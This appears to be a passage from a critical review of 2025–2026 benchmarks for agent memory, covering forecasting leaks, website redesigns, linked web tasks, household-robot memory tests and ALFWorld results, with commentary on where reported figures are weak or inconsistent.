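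Zhang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1-mini on 500 questions from Prophet Arena, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets. These are the weekly Brier scores:

| Week | Without memory | With Live-Evo | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
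| 7 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Memory improved the average by 20.8%. Zhang and colleagues say that it helped in every week, but it did slightly worse in the first and tied in the ninth. They also argue that the agent kept getting better with experience, because its lead in simulated betting returns widened. A running total widens whenever there is any advantage at all, so this doesn't show that the advantage grew. The weekly scores suggest that it didn't. The average improvement was 0.046 in the first five weeks and 0.036 in the last five, with almost nothing in the final two. (The agent without memory also had two of its best scores in those weeks, which left less to gain.)

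GPT-4.1-mini's 20.8% improvement on Prophet Arena hasn't carried over to other models or to FutureX, another forecasting benchmark, either. On the same Prophet Arena questions, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B improved by 3.0% to 4.5%. On FutureX, the change for four models ranged from a 4.4% improvement to a 1.3% decline, which was GPT-4.1-mini's result.

### How date filters leak the future

To test forecasts of past events, researchers have to hide everything published after a cutoff date. Limiting an ordinary search engine to results up to that date is easy, but when Goel and colleagues tried this with Brave, the results still revealed later information.

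In one run, the simulated date was 30 January 2026 and the agent had to forecast which country would win silver in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. It searched for pages from 1 to 30 January. Brave returned a page dated 9 January, but the extract below the link named all three medallists from the race, which was held on 8 February. Someone had updated the page after the race, but it still had its old date.

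Filtered search results can hint at an answer even when no page gives it away, because search engines rank pages partly by what has happened since publication. An obscure article about an eventual winner, for example, may rise to the top. FutureSim avoids both kinds of leak by searching a local collection of news articles, saved as they stood on a known date. The software hides later articles and blocks access to the live web. The model that measures similarity between texts finished training in mid-2025, so later events can't influence which articles it ranks as relevant.

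Zhang and colleagues searched the live web with date limits on their Google queries, but their worked example suggests that later information leaked through. The agent had to forecast an American football game between Cincinnati and Pittsburgh on 16 October 2025. According to the log, its last search returned results that "confirm the game conclusion", and its stated reasons mention a 33–31 victory, which looks very much like the game's result. The agent still gave Cincinnati, the winner, only a 55% chance. The example is also unreliable because the printed Brier scores (0.53 without memory and 0.25 with it) don't match the printed forecasts. By the paper's formula, the scores should be 0.85 and 0.41.

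A leak can help the agent with memory more than the agent without it, even though both use the same search engine. In this example, the guideline was to look for information from close to the game. An agent that follows it is more likely to find pages written after the game. If it does, its forecast improves, and the system raises the weight of the experiences that led it there. The system can therefore learn to exploit a leak without anyone intending it. One example can't show how often this happened, but it makes the 20.8% figure hard to accept as it stands.

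FutureSim works only for models whose training ended before the events it replays, since a model trained on news from early 2026 may already know some of the answers. Goel and colleagues plan to keep replacing the questions and articles, but then older and newer models will have answered different questions. Running the test costs about $50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 for Qwen3.6 Plus, plus up to $50 to check the answers. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on monthly subscriptions of about $220 each and estimate that paying by the token could cost ten times as much.

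### The same website in six designs

TimeWarp tests agents on websites whose design changes while their content stays the same. It has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Versions 1 to 5 run roughly from the early web to the present, and version 6 is a plain, minimal design. People wrote 231 goals, each of which works on every version.

The versions differ in how they work as well as in colours and fonts. In the oldest version of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and finds only exact titles. In the newest version of the news site, the agent has to click an icon to open the search box. Version 5 of the shop interrupts the agent with pop-up advertisements.

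Ishmam and Marino trained small models on successful attempts by GPT-5 and then tested them on all six versions. These are the success rates, in percent, for Qwen-3 4B:

| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
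| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 raised the model's success on that version by one point but cut its success on version 5 by about half. It made little difference on version 2, but the losses grew from version 3 to version 5 as the designs became less like version 1. Training on version 5 caused similar losses on the earlier versions. A model trained on five versions did better on every version, including version 6, which was not used in training.

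Some of that improvement may come from the amount of training data rather than its variety. Five versions presumably supply about five times as many training examples as one, and Ishmam and Marino found that scores rose roughly in line with the number of examples. A fair comparison would use the same total number of examples whether they came from one version or five.

Models that work from images were even more sensitive to design. Qwen-3 VL 8B used screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links, and completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version. When it read the page's code instead, its success rates on the best and worst versions differed by only 7.4 points. People completed about 97% of tasks in almost every version. The models tested are small, and current agents may cope much better with an unfamiliar page.

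TimeWarp tests how training transfers to a new website design but, because it is a bounded suite, not whether an agent's memory remains useful after a redesign. In one small experiment, Ishmam and Marino trained models on version 6 and then on version 1, and the models then did worse on version 6. This is forgetting in the older sense, caused by changes to the weights. The websites could also be used to test memory, by giving an agent a stream of tasks that switches from version 4 to version 5 halfway through and comparing the results with a stateless run.

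Cost is an obstacle to building more tests like this. According to Ishmam and Marino, a new domain costs about six times as much as one in a conventional web benchmark, because every site needs six working versions. They therefore stopped at three sites, though they would have liked to add social media, online office tools, streaming services, and government and healthcare portals.

### Stored procedures on a redesigned page

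These results are relevant to Agent Workflow Memory (the AWM of the earlier experiments), which stores workflows for reuse. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRIVE* that these stored workflows mix general knowledge with details of particular sites. Searching for routes before booking a flight works on almost any travel site, but the position of the search button is specific to one site and can change when that site is redesigned.

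Suppose an agent stores the procedure "type the query into the box at the top, then press Enter" while using an older version of TimeWarp's news site. On version 5, the box appears only after the agent clicks an icon, so the first step fails, although the stored goal of finding an article by searching is still correct.

TimeWarp's training results suggest that written procedures, such as those Agent Workflow Memory stores, will break when a website is redesigned. This evidence is indirect, because an agent reading a procedure can notice that the search box is missing and look for another way to search, which may be harder for a model that learned the habit through training. Nobody has yet tested Agent Workflow Memory on TimeWarp's redesigns.

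Liu and colleagues' DRIVE system stores advice about the task in plain language and, separately, page operations as small programs. After a failure, DRIVE uses a language model to judge whether the same plan could have worked with different clicks. If so, it repairs the program and leaves the advice unchanged. The system completed 52.8% of tasks across five kinds of site in WebArena, 7.3 points more than the same agent without stored skills. However, WebArena's sites keep the same design, so this result doesn't show that the separation helps after a redesign.

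A side result from TimeWarp offers some support. To collect training examples, people refined a written plan for each task on one version of a site, and GPT-5 then followed the plans on all six versions, completing 757 of 768 tasks. GPT-5 also received the desired outcome of each task, which made the job much easier. Still, plans written for one design were usable on the others, which a list of exact clicks wouldn't be.

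### When the agent makes the changes

An agent also changes the web by using it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* has 510 chains of tasks in simulated versions of four web applications, including Gmail and PayPal. In one Gmail chain, the agent has to create a label, rename it, and then find a particular email and attach the label to it. A mistake in the first step can make the third impossible. After each step, a program checks the application's data for the right change, so an agent gets no credit for merely claiming success. A chain succeeds only if every step passes.

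The researchers gave Qwen3-32B a playbook of advice that the memory system ACE had written from earlier attempts. On three-step chains in Gmail, the model's success rate rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. If steps succeed or fail independently, the success rate per step rose from about 69% to 78%. The playbook helped at every chain length, though success was close to zero at ten steps with or without it.

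A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, completed no chains longer than one step before training. After training on successful attempts by larger models, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

The researchers probably tested the playbook on the same chains that ACE used to write it. In each run, ACE drew on about 25 to 30 chains, and the researchers say they held none back for testing. They then measured success on 30 chains. Some of the 14-point rise may come from remembering how to do those particular tasks, and the rest from advice that would help with new ones. Testing on a separate set of chains would show how much comes from each.

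The researchers attribute the decline on longer chains to the growing record of past actions, which the model has trouble using. For Gmail, there is a simpler explanation:

| Steps in the chain | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, measured | 70% | 30% | 23% | 0% |
| Expected if each step independently succeeds 70% of the time | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

The measured rates are about what ordinary mistakes would add up to, even if the length of the record added no difficulty. The chains also differ in more than length. In the contacts application, DeepSeek completed 91% of three-step chains but only 75% of single steps, so the single steps there must have been harder.

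The main limitation for testing memory is that the agent keeps one conversation and one browser session open throughout each chain, so the label's new name is still in the context window when the agent needs it. The chains therefore test whether an agent can build on its own actions within a session. Only the playbook carries over from one chain to the next. Ending the conversation after each step would make the same tasks test stored memory, and the program would still check every result.

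### Getting better at searching

Besides carrying facts forward, a search agent could learn how to search, for example which sources to trust or when to drop an unpromising lead, and then use that skill on unrelated questions. Several systems from 2026 attempt this.

*APEX* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a summary of each past search and distils related summaries into written skills, one document for each type of question. A planning model reads both the summaries and the skills before it starts a new search. The system averaged 69.5% accuracy across four sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points without the summaries, 3.1 without the skills, and 10.1 without either. The last drop is about twice the sum of the other two, which suggests that the summaries and skills can largely substitute for each other.

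The 10.1 points probably overstate the gain from memory. Ding and colleagues trained the planning model with stored searches and skills in its prompt, so removing them tests it under conditions it wasn't trained for. A planning model trained to work without memory would be a better baseline. Their system's lead of 14.7 points over GPT-5.4, across seven sets of questions, is even weaker evidence of that gain, because GPT-5.4 had to answer without any search tools.

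Another test comes closer to measuring learning over time. When APEX wrote its skills once and never revised them, accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so updating the skills with new experience did help. The system also adjusts the planning model's weights while it answers test questions, using language models to judge the answers, and turning this off lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Both figures are averages over whole question sets, so they don't show whether the system answered later questions more accurately than earlier ones.

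Qiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Intelligence Agent*, take a similar approach. Their system stores compressed records of past searches, successful and failed, and trains its planning model on them between batches of questions. It then clears some of the records to stop the store from growing indefinitely. They report that the system raised GPT-5.4's performance by up to 9% on LiveVQA, a set of questions about images, and by up to 6% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, the system came within three points of APEX.

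Zhang and colleagues also tested Live-Evo on Xbench-DeepResearch, a set of research questions. They split the questions into ten groups and let the agent learn from each group before starting the next, so the test is a genuine stream. Live-Evo answered 46% correctly, compared with 40% for another memory system and 43% to 45% for two research agents. They don't report a score for Live-Evo with its memory turned off, so the gain from experience is unknown.

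## Remembering the state of a home

*What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots need to store the right information the first time because recovering it later can be slow or impossible. A search agent can usually reload a web page it has forgotten, but a household robot that forgets where it saw a mug may have to go from room to room opening cupboards. If someone has rearranged a shelf in the meantime, searching won't show how it looked before.

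A robot sees only the room it is in. Its knowledge of the rest of the home comes from earlier visits, and people move things between those visits. *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (2026) and *Robocasa-Mem* (2026) both test memory in robots that move around and handle objects. *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* adds that the robot's own actions can hide things, for example when it closes a drawer. Each new observation may also contradict an older record.

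### An object moved twice

Suppose a laptop starts the day on the desk, where the robot sees it.

| Time | What happens | Where the laptop is | What the robot has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Bob carries it to the sofa while the robot watches | Sofa | Saw it on the sofa |
| 10:00 | The robot goes to the kitchen | Sofa | Last saw it on the sofa |
| 10:30 | Alice takes it to the bedroom | Bedroom | Last saw it on the sofa |
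| 11:00 | Alice tells the robot that she left it in the bedroom | Bedroom | Last saw it on the sofa, but Alice says the bedroom |

At 10:45, a robot that relies on its latest sighting will go to the sofa and not find the laptop. It has no way to determine where the laptop is, but it could take into account that its record is almost two hours old and that other people are at home. After 11:00 the bedroom is the best guess, although the only evidence for it is what Alice said.

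If Bob then asks where the laptop was before he moved it, the answer is the desk. A robot that deleted each old location when it saved a new one couldn't tell him.

### Household logs in WorldLines

*WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests memory on logs covering several days in simulated homes. A language model first invents a project for the household, such as reorganising the bathroom storage, and plans each day around it. Language models then play the residents and the robot, proposing dialogue, physical actions such as picking up a cup, and device changes such as setting a timer. A rule-based program checks each action against the current state of the home and records its effect only if the action is possible. For example, someone whose hands are full cannot pick up another object. In some sessions, a resident acts while the robot is elsewhere.

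The logs supply both questions and planning tasks. Each question or task has a cutoff time, and the memory system receives only the visible history from before that time. In one log, Bob's weekend coffee routine is set for 08:30. Two nights later he sets the timer to 04:00 by mistake, and in the morning the robot corrects it to 07:00. The question asks for the mistaken time and the corrected one. Mem0 retrieved the weekend routine and answered 08:30 and 07:00 instead of 04:00 and 07:00.

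In a planning task, the robot uses the same kind of history but must produce a list of actions. For example, to prepare the living room for a film, it needs to know where things are, which devices are on and what the residents like. There are 310 questions but only 21 planning tasks, which average 7.6 actions and 3.1 facts to remember about the home.

Zhang and colleagues compared five memory systems, including their own, ObsMem. Each system could pass up to five records to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote answers for GPT-4o to judge. The last two columns show how often the records included a relevant session and what share of the necessary events they covered.

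| Memory | Questions | Planning | Relevant session found | Necessary events found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObsMem | 0.713 | 0.684 | 0.879 | 0.537 |
| A-Mem | 0.575 | 0.542 | 0.839 | 0.355 |
| Mem0 | 0.554 | 0.526 | 0.823 | 0.378 |
| GraphMem | 0.457 | 0.481 | 0.806 | 0.243 |
| MemoryOS | 0.312 | 0.337 | 0.452 | 0.085 |

Questions and planning rank the systems in the same order, and no system's two scores differ by more than 0.033. The test is too weak to show that a robot that remembers the home can also act on what it remembers, because the judge only read the plans and nobody ran them in the simulator. Zhang and colleagues checked the judge against people on 80 answers to questions, but not on plans. The planning scores are also inconsistent with the paper's definition of them as the average of four ratings. ObsMem's printed ratings average 0.697, but its reported score is 0.684, and the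 other systems show similar gaps.

The gap between finding the right session and finding the right event is much larger. Four of the systems usually retrieved something from a relevant session, but even ObsMem missed nearly half of the events it needed. One evening at home can include a dozen changes, so a record from the right session may describe the wrong one.

The systems tested on WorldLines work from written logs, so the benchmark doesn't establish whether an agent can retain what it sees or hears, as *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) points out.

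### Recording who could have seen what

ObsMem labels each event with a list of who could observe it. If the robot isn't on the list, the event doesn't enter its memory. If the event is a person speaking, ObsMem stores what they said as a report, separately from what the robot saw. Alice's remark about the bedroom would therefore count as evidence that she said it, and as weaker evidence about the laptop.

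The system keeps events, current states and future commitments in separate stores. When an object moves, its current location changes but the old one stays in a history, which is what Bob's question about the desk requires. A further store rates how far the robot can rely on each fact:

- fresh, if the robot saw it and nothing relevant has happened since
- stale, if the robot only heard about it, or if something has happened that could have changed it
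- uncertain, if several such things have happened or several people were involved
- contradicted, if other evidence conflicts with it

In the laptop example, the sofa is fresh at 9:00 and should become stale once Alice has been in the room. But ObsMem keeps events the robot didn't see out of its memory, and the paper doesn't explain how the robot would find out that Alice had been there. The logs also come with labels for who observed what, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras and microphones.

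Zhang and colleagues removed parts of ObsMem one at a time and tested each version on a subset of 62 questions. The score fell from 0.699 to 0.651 without the reliability ratings, and to 0.435 without the step in which a language model picks the most useful records. Tracking who saw what may therefore account for little of ObsMem's lead.

Six of the 62 questions were about changes hidden from the robot until it observed them. ObsMem scored 0.278 on these with the ratings and zero without them. Each question was scored from 0 to 3, so 0.278 is five points out of 18. The ratings may well help with unseen changes, but six questions are too few to establish that, and both scores are poor.

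### EMem-Bench: acting on the past

*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (EMem-Bench; Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to carry out its plan, whereas WorldLines only requires the plan to look right. The benchmark has 2,554 episodes in simulated homes. In each one, the agent receives a record of earlier activity and then a task, which it has up to eight actions to complete. It succeeds if the simulator ends up in the required state, such as a book being in the robot's hand.

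The episodes fall into four families. The table shows success rates in percent for two models working from the full history, and for the smaller model using EMem, Liang and colleagues' memory system.

| Family | Episodes | What the history shows | What the agent has to do | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini with EMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive Observation | 1,036 | An object in view during some other chore | Find it | 67.0 | 55.1 | 71.2 |
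| Dynamic Tracking | 1,052 | An object whose place or state changes | Act on the latest state | 53.9 | 25.8 | 58.1 |
| Interaction Failure | 263 | A failed action, such as trying a locked drawer | Use a different drawer | 60.5 | 19.0 | 44.1 |
| Experience Generalization | 203 | Someone moving several misplaced objects to the same spot | Put a new object of that kind there | 75.4 | 41.4 | 62.1 |

In one Dynamic Tracking episode, a book moves from the bed to a box and then to a desk. A planning program surrounds the important part of each history with unrelated chores in other rooms, discarding any chore that touches the relevant object or reveals the answer. In a typical episode, more than 50 steps separate the last useful evidence from the task.

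Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 16 models tested, averaging 64.2%. GPT-5.4 averaged 56.8% and GPT-5.4-mini 35.3%. Several models built for robotics did badly, including Cambrian-S, which averaged 0.8%. Stronger general models have come out since.

Because only the final state counts, an agent can go to the wrong place first and still succeed. Liang and colleagues therefore also count how often an agent makes a mistake that the history should have prevented. In Dynamic Tracking, GPT-5.4-mini made such a mistake in 63.6% of episodes and Gemini 3 Flash in 34.9%.

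They also ran the comparison that MemoryArena lacks. On 800 episodes, GPT-5.4-mini attempted the same tasks with different amounts of history:

| History given | Average | Passive Observation | Dynamic Tracking | Interaction Failure | Experience Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 36.6 | 58.0 | 28.5 | 19.0 | 41.0 |
| All but the decisive evidence | 15.2 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 14.5 |
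| None | 11.0 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 19.0 | 5.5 |
| Only the decisive fact | 69.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 48.0 | 58.0 |

Providing the full history raised the model's score by 25.6 points over providing none, or 29% of the headroom. Liang and colleagues conclude that success on the benchmark requires memory. That holds on average, but in Interaction Failure the model did equally well with no history, and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did worse with the history than without it. Both improved when they were told only the decisive fact, such as that a drawer was locked. They could use that fact at least some of the time, but didn't pick it out of a long record.

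In the standard setting, the model reads the history as text and sees only the current image. When Liang and colleagues added as many past images as would fit, its average fell from 36.6% to 26.2%. EMem goes through the past images one at a time and stores notes and selected pictures, so its 23.6-point advantage over the plain model reflects both better organisation and access to past images, which the plain model did not have.

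The other memory systems had very uneven results. TeleMem had the best score of anything tested on Dynamic Tracking (72.0%), which measures how well a system tracks where objects are. But it scored only 4.2% on Interaction Failure, which measures whether a system remembers failed actions, such as trying to open a drawer that wouldn't open.

Liang and colleagues also sorted 400 of GPT-5.4-mini's failures by cause. In 61.3% of them, the model acted against evidence in its own history, for example by returning to an object's old location. In Interaction Failure, the usual problem was that the model had the relevant history but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Few failures came from carrying out a correct plan badly.

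### How EMBER-Bench rules out guessing

An agent can answer many questions about a home from what it currently sees. If there is a dirty pan in the sink, for example, it can guess the next step without remembering who used the pan. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put most of their effort in *EMBER-Bench* into excluding such questions.

The benchmark has 699 four-option questions about first-person videos of people doing 189 household tasks. For 548 of the questions, the video stops partway through and the model must choose what to do next. In one, a person is preparing a plate of fruit that needs at least 12 grapes, and someone else takes a few. The right next step is to add more grapes, although the plate looks ready to serve. Some tasks proceed normally, while others include accidents by the person, interference by someone else, or, in longer tasks, both.

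Cai and colleagues first gave models each next-action question with its goal and options but no pictures, in three rounds, to catch questions whose wording gave away the answer. They then added the current frame, and revised or dropped questions that could be answered without the history. The wrong options are actions that would make sense to someone who had missed or misread an earlier event. Reviewers also checked that the earlier video supports one option and excludes the others.

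On the finished questions, 16 models averaged 26.5% without the history, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This is partly because models helped to screen the questions, but it means that almost any score above 25% comes from using the history. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 30.3% without the history to 58.4% with it, and GPT-6 Sol rose from 25.7% to 44.2%. Qwen3-VL 235B stayed at about 26.5%, so the video history did not help it.

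Over all 699 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 61.2% and GPT-6 Sol scored 46.2%. Two people averaged 98.3%. Cai and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the lowest level available, which put the models at a disadvantage. When they asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to consider first whether an earlier event still mattered, its score on a subset of 151 questions rose from 47.0% to 55.0%. Two smaller models showed no clear change.

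On the same subset, a written log of every completed action raised the average of six models by only 1.6 points. Adding the cause and consequence of each accident raised it by another 13.0. In one case, the log records that an arm hit an apple on the table, and the added note records that the apple rolled onto the floor. The models apparently had trouble inferring the second event from the first, or seeing it in the video.

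For those 151 moments, Cai and colleagues also told the models the correct next action and asked which of four earlier clips had made it necessary. Models were no more likely to have chosen the right action when they picked the right clip (33.6%) than when they picked the wrong one (34.2%). Naming the action may make the clip easy to match, so this doesn't prove that the models understood the cause and then ignored it.

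In EMem-Bench and EMBER-Bench, the history always contains the decisive evidence, because the task would otherwise have no fair answer. Neither therefore covers changes the robot did not see, such as Alice moving the laptop while the robot was in the kitchen. Among these benchmarks, only WorldLines includes questions about such changes, and it reports separate results for only six of them.

### One long task or many linked ones

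LongAct, the benchmark in *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), gives the agent no history. The agent starts in an unfamiliar simulated home with a long instruction, such as to set up a bedroom for study, and learns about the home only by walking around and handling things. Each of the 300 tasks has about nine goals. A person needs more than 500 steps to finish one, and agents often need over 2,000. At the end, a program compares the objects in the home with a checklist.

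| Agent | Goals met | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Person using a keyboard and mouse | 92.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 with HoloMind | 59.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with HoloMind | 51.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues' own agent software, HoloMind, adds a planner, a map of objects it has seen, a record of past actions and lessons, and a critic that looks for mistakes. Removing the record of actions and lessons left the share of goals met unchanged at 51.3%, but the robot needed 31% more navigation steps. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the agent without its map, which stores the state of the home.

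Of the failures examined, 46.3% came from carrying out actions, 27.7% from planning, and 26.0% from perception or memory, such as failing to recall an object or recalling the wrong one. EMem-Bench found few action errors, but its tasks require at most eight actions.

A very long task needs a lot of memory, but the agent can more easily decide what to remember because it knows its goals from the start. If the instruction mentions a mug, the agent can note every mug it passes. In a stream of linked tasks, it has to decide what to keep before it knows what later tasks will require. LongAct's homes also have no residents to move things, so they stay as the agent leaves them.

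Zhu and colleagues measure improvement, but only within a task. Their Improvement Rate measures whether the agent gains points faster from one segment of a run to the next. An agent that meets goals at a steady pace scores zero, while one that explores first and meets its goals later scores well. A high score may reflect useful knowledge of the home or just easier goals at the end. HoloMind can carry lessons from one task to the next, but the paper doesn't report whether later tasks go better.

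### Supplied history or the agent's own

LongAct is the only one of these benchmarks in which the agent experiences the earlier events itself. The others give it a supplied history, a record that the benchmark's creators wrote or collected.

| Benchmark | Source of the history | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| WorldLines | Language models playing residents and a robot | Answers questions and writes plans |
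| EMem-Bench | Scripted activity in a simulator | Takes up to eight actions |
| EMBER-Bench | Video of people doing chores | Chooses one of four options |
| LongAct | The agent's own actions | Continues the task |

A test that supplies the history can't show whether the agent would have gathered the right evidence. An agent exploring on its own might never have opened the wardrobe, or might have been looking the other way when Alice picked up the laptop. The test measures storage only if the agent has to decide what to keep before it learns the task. EMem builds its memory before the task arrives, so a poor choice of what to keep will hurt its performance later. A model that gets the whole video together with the question, as in EMBER-Bench, doesn't have to make that choice.

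Benchmarks can supply a fixed history so that every system faces the same past. If two robots explore a home freely and one happens to pass the sofa at the right moment, it will answer better without having a better memory. Wang and colleagues designed their benchmark, MeMoREval, to avoid this problem. In each of its 53 tasks, a robot follows a fixed script through a simulated building while the memory system records what it sees, without knowing what the later request will be. The agent must then submit a complete plan, which runs without new observations, so it can't make up for a bad memory by searching the cabinets for a mug.

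This makes it possible to test small design choices. With their main model, Wang and colleagues found that storing camera images worked better than storing written descriptions of them, and cost less to record. A description might mention several mugs on a counter but not their colours, which the agent needs if someone asks for the orange one. Liang and colleagues removed one piece of evidence and left everything else in place, which would also be very hard to do with an agent that makes its own history.

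But a supplied history may be better than any the agent would have produced itself. *MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave a model near-perfect routes through a simulated warehouse. With two kinds of memory that preserve the route itself, the model succeeded 95% to 100% of the time when it started from the same spot as the recorded route. From a new starting point, both success rates fell by 48 to 49 percentage points. In another test, the researchers blocked an aisle that the recorded routes used. The model kept 39.3% of its earlier success with a written summary of past routes, compared with 44.8% with no past routes. An agent's own records would also include wrong turns, failed attempts and outdated routes, and these results don't show how well the agent would cope with them.

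None of these benchmarks tests each system twice in the same home, once with a supplied history and once with whatever it gathered itself. That would be one way to separate the two abilities, because the difference in scores would show how much the system loses by looking in the wrong places.

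## Learning skills over a sequence of embodied tasks

A robot may remember where everything is in a home without getting better at handling those objects. Researchers use two separate approaches to test whether practice improves an agent's skills. Some give language-model agents household tasks in a text simulator and let them store their experience. Others train robot control models on one task after another and check whether each round of training damages skills learned earlier.

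### Voyager, Continual World and LIBERO

*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that learned to play Minecraft by writing programs. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), one part of the agent chose the next task from what was nearby and in the inventory, a second wrote JavaScript to carry out the task, and a third checked the result. If the agent tried to make an iron sword without enough iron, the checker reported the shortage and the agent tried again. Programs that worked went into a library, and the agent could build on them later.

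The most relevant test in *Voyager* put the agent into a new Minecraft world with its old library of programs. Its memories of places were useless there, so any advantage had to come from the programs. *Voyager* reports that the agent used them to solve new tasks, while other methods struggled. But the agent controlled its character through a software interface, much as agents do in MultiAgentBench's Minecraft task, so it never had to learn the movements.

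Robot-learning researchers studied those movements by training control policies, the networks that turn what a robot senses into motion. Continual World (2021), the source of one of the forward-transfer formulas given earlier, trained a simulated arm on 20 tasks in turn. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced a larger set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and later studies mostly use four groups of ten. Each group changes something different from task to task:

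| Group | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The objects and the goal | Where the object to pick up is |
| Object | The pick-and-place action | Which object to pick up |
| Goal | The objects and their layout | What the robot has to do with them |
| LIBERO-10 | Very little | Scenes, objects and actions, in longer tasks |

If a robot transfers well in one group and badly in another, the difference suggests which kind of knowledge it failed to carry over.

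### Household tasks in a text simulator

Language-model agents usually practise in ALFWorld, a simulated home where they act by typing commands such as "open", "take" and "heat". It has six kinds of task, including putting a clean, heated or cooled object in a given place. Three recent papers each test memory on 134 of these tasks, but they differ in where the agent's experience comes from.

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) runs the 134 tasks as one stream. After each task, the agent is told whether it succeeded, and on the next it can retrieve the four most similar past experiences. The paper's own system, ReMem, also lets the agent discard unhelpful experiences while it works.

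*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) supplies the agent with a history that includes 2,204 records of ALFWorld tasks, followed by records from nine other environments, such as shopping sites and databases. LifeMem groups records that follow a similar workflow and writes general advice for each group.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mem-π*, split ALFWorld into 3,553 practice tasks and 134 test tasks. They train a model separate from the agent's on hints from the practice tasks. At test time, this model either writes a short hint for the agent or gives none. The memory is in this model's weights, which don't change during the test.

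These are the ALFWorld success rates in percent:

| Paper | Agent's model | No memory | Simple retrieval | The paper's own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo-Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 59 | 66 |
| Evo-Memory | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 74 | 92 |
| LifeMem | GPT-4o-mini | 10.5 | 44.8 | 58.2 |
| LifeMem | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.0 | 60.5 | 55.2 |
| LifeMem | Qwen3-32B | 41.8 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Mem-π | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9 | 75.0 | 84.7 |
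| Mem-π | GPT-5.4-mini | 85.3 | 87.1 | 91.6 |

Experience from earlier tasks helped in every row, and simple retrieval provided much of the benefit in the first five. With DeepSeek, simple retrieval beat LifeMem. More elaborate memory did not always help. In Evo-Memory, Mem0, A-Mem and Agent Workflow Memory all scored within three points of the agent without memory. In LifeMem's tests, ExpeL, which extracts general lessons, cut DeepSeek's score from 47.0% to 21.6%.

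For the weakest models, some of the improvement may come from learning how to phrase commands in ALFWorld, which does not necessarily make them better at housework. GPT-4o-mini solved only about one task in ten without memory. LifeMem's prompt warns the agent always to use "move" when putting an object down, and Qiu and colleagues say that the recorded examples show the agent the right format.

With stronger models, the problem is instead that they have little room to improve. GPT-5.4-mini starts at 85.3%, so Mem-π's gain of 6.3 points is 43% of the possible improvement but only about eight more tasks out of 134. Newer models will probably have even less room to improve.

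The Evo-Memory results also depend on the agent knowing which attempts worked. When Wei and colleagues stored failures alongside successes, simple retrieval with Gemini fell from 59% to 25%, about the same as with no memory. ReMem fell less, from 66% to 57%. With Claude, neither method got worse. ALFWorld reports success automatically, but a robot in a real kitchen would often have to judge success itself.

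### Independent tasks in a row

ALFWorld's tasks were separate to begin with, and putting them in a row doesn't make them depend on each other. An egg heated in task 12 doesn't stay hot for task 13, and an agent that skipped the first 100 tasks could still attempt the next one. This differs from how Wei and colleagues describe their streams, as sequences in which earlier tasks provide information or strategies that later ones need.

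Such a stream can still show whether an agent recognises a familiar kind of task and reuses what worked. The 134 tasks fall into six kinds, so each kind comes up about 22 times on average. An agent that has learned to heat an egg can follow the same steps for a potato, even if it has to find the potato first.

Wei and colleagues found that ReMem's gains were larger in sets whose tasks were more alike, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. However, they measured gain against a baseline called History, so a gain doesn't always mean that ReMem did better than an agent with no memory. On a set of planning puzzles, Gemini scored 22% with ReMem and 8% with History, but it also scored 22% with ReAct, the no-memory agent in the table above.

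A high average over the stream doesn't show that the agent kept improving, because it might have learned everything useful from the first ten tasks. The paper plots ReMem's running success rate, but labels the plots "not learning curves" in the caption.

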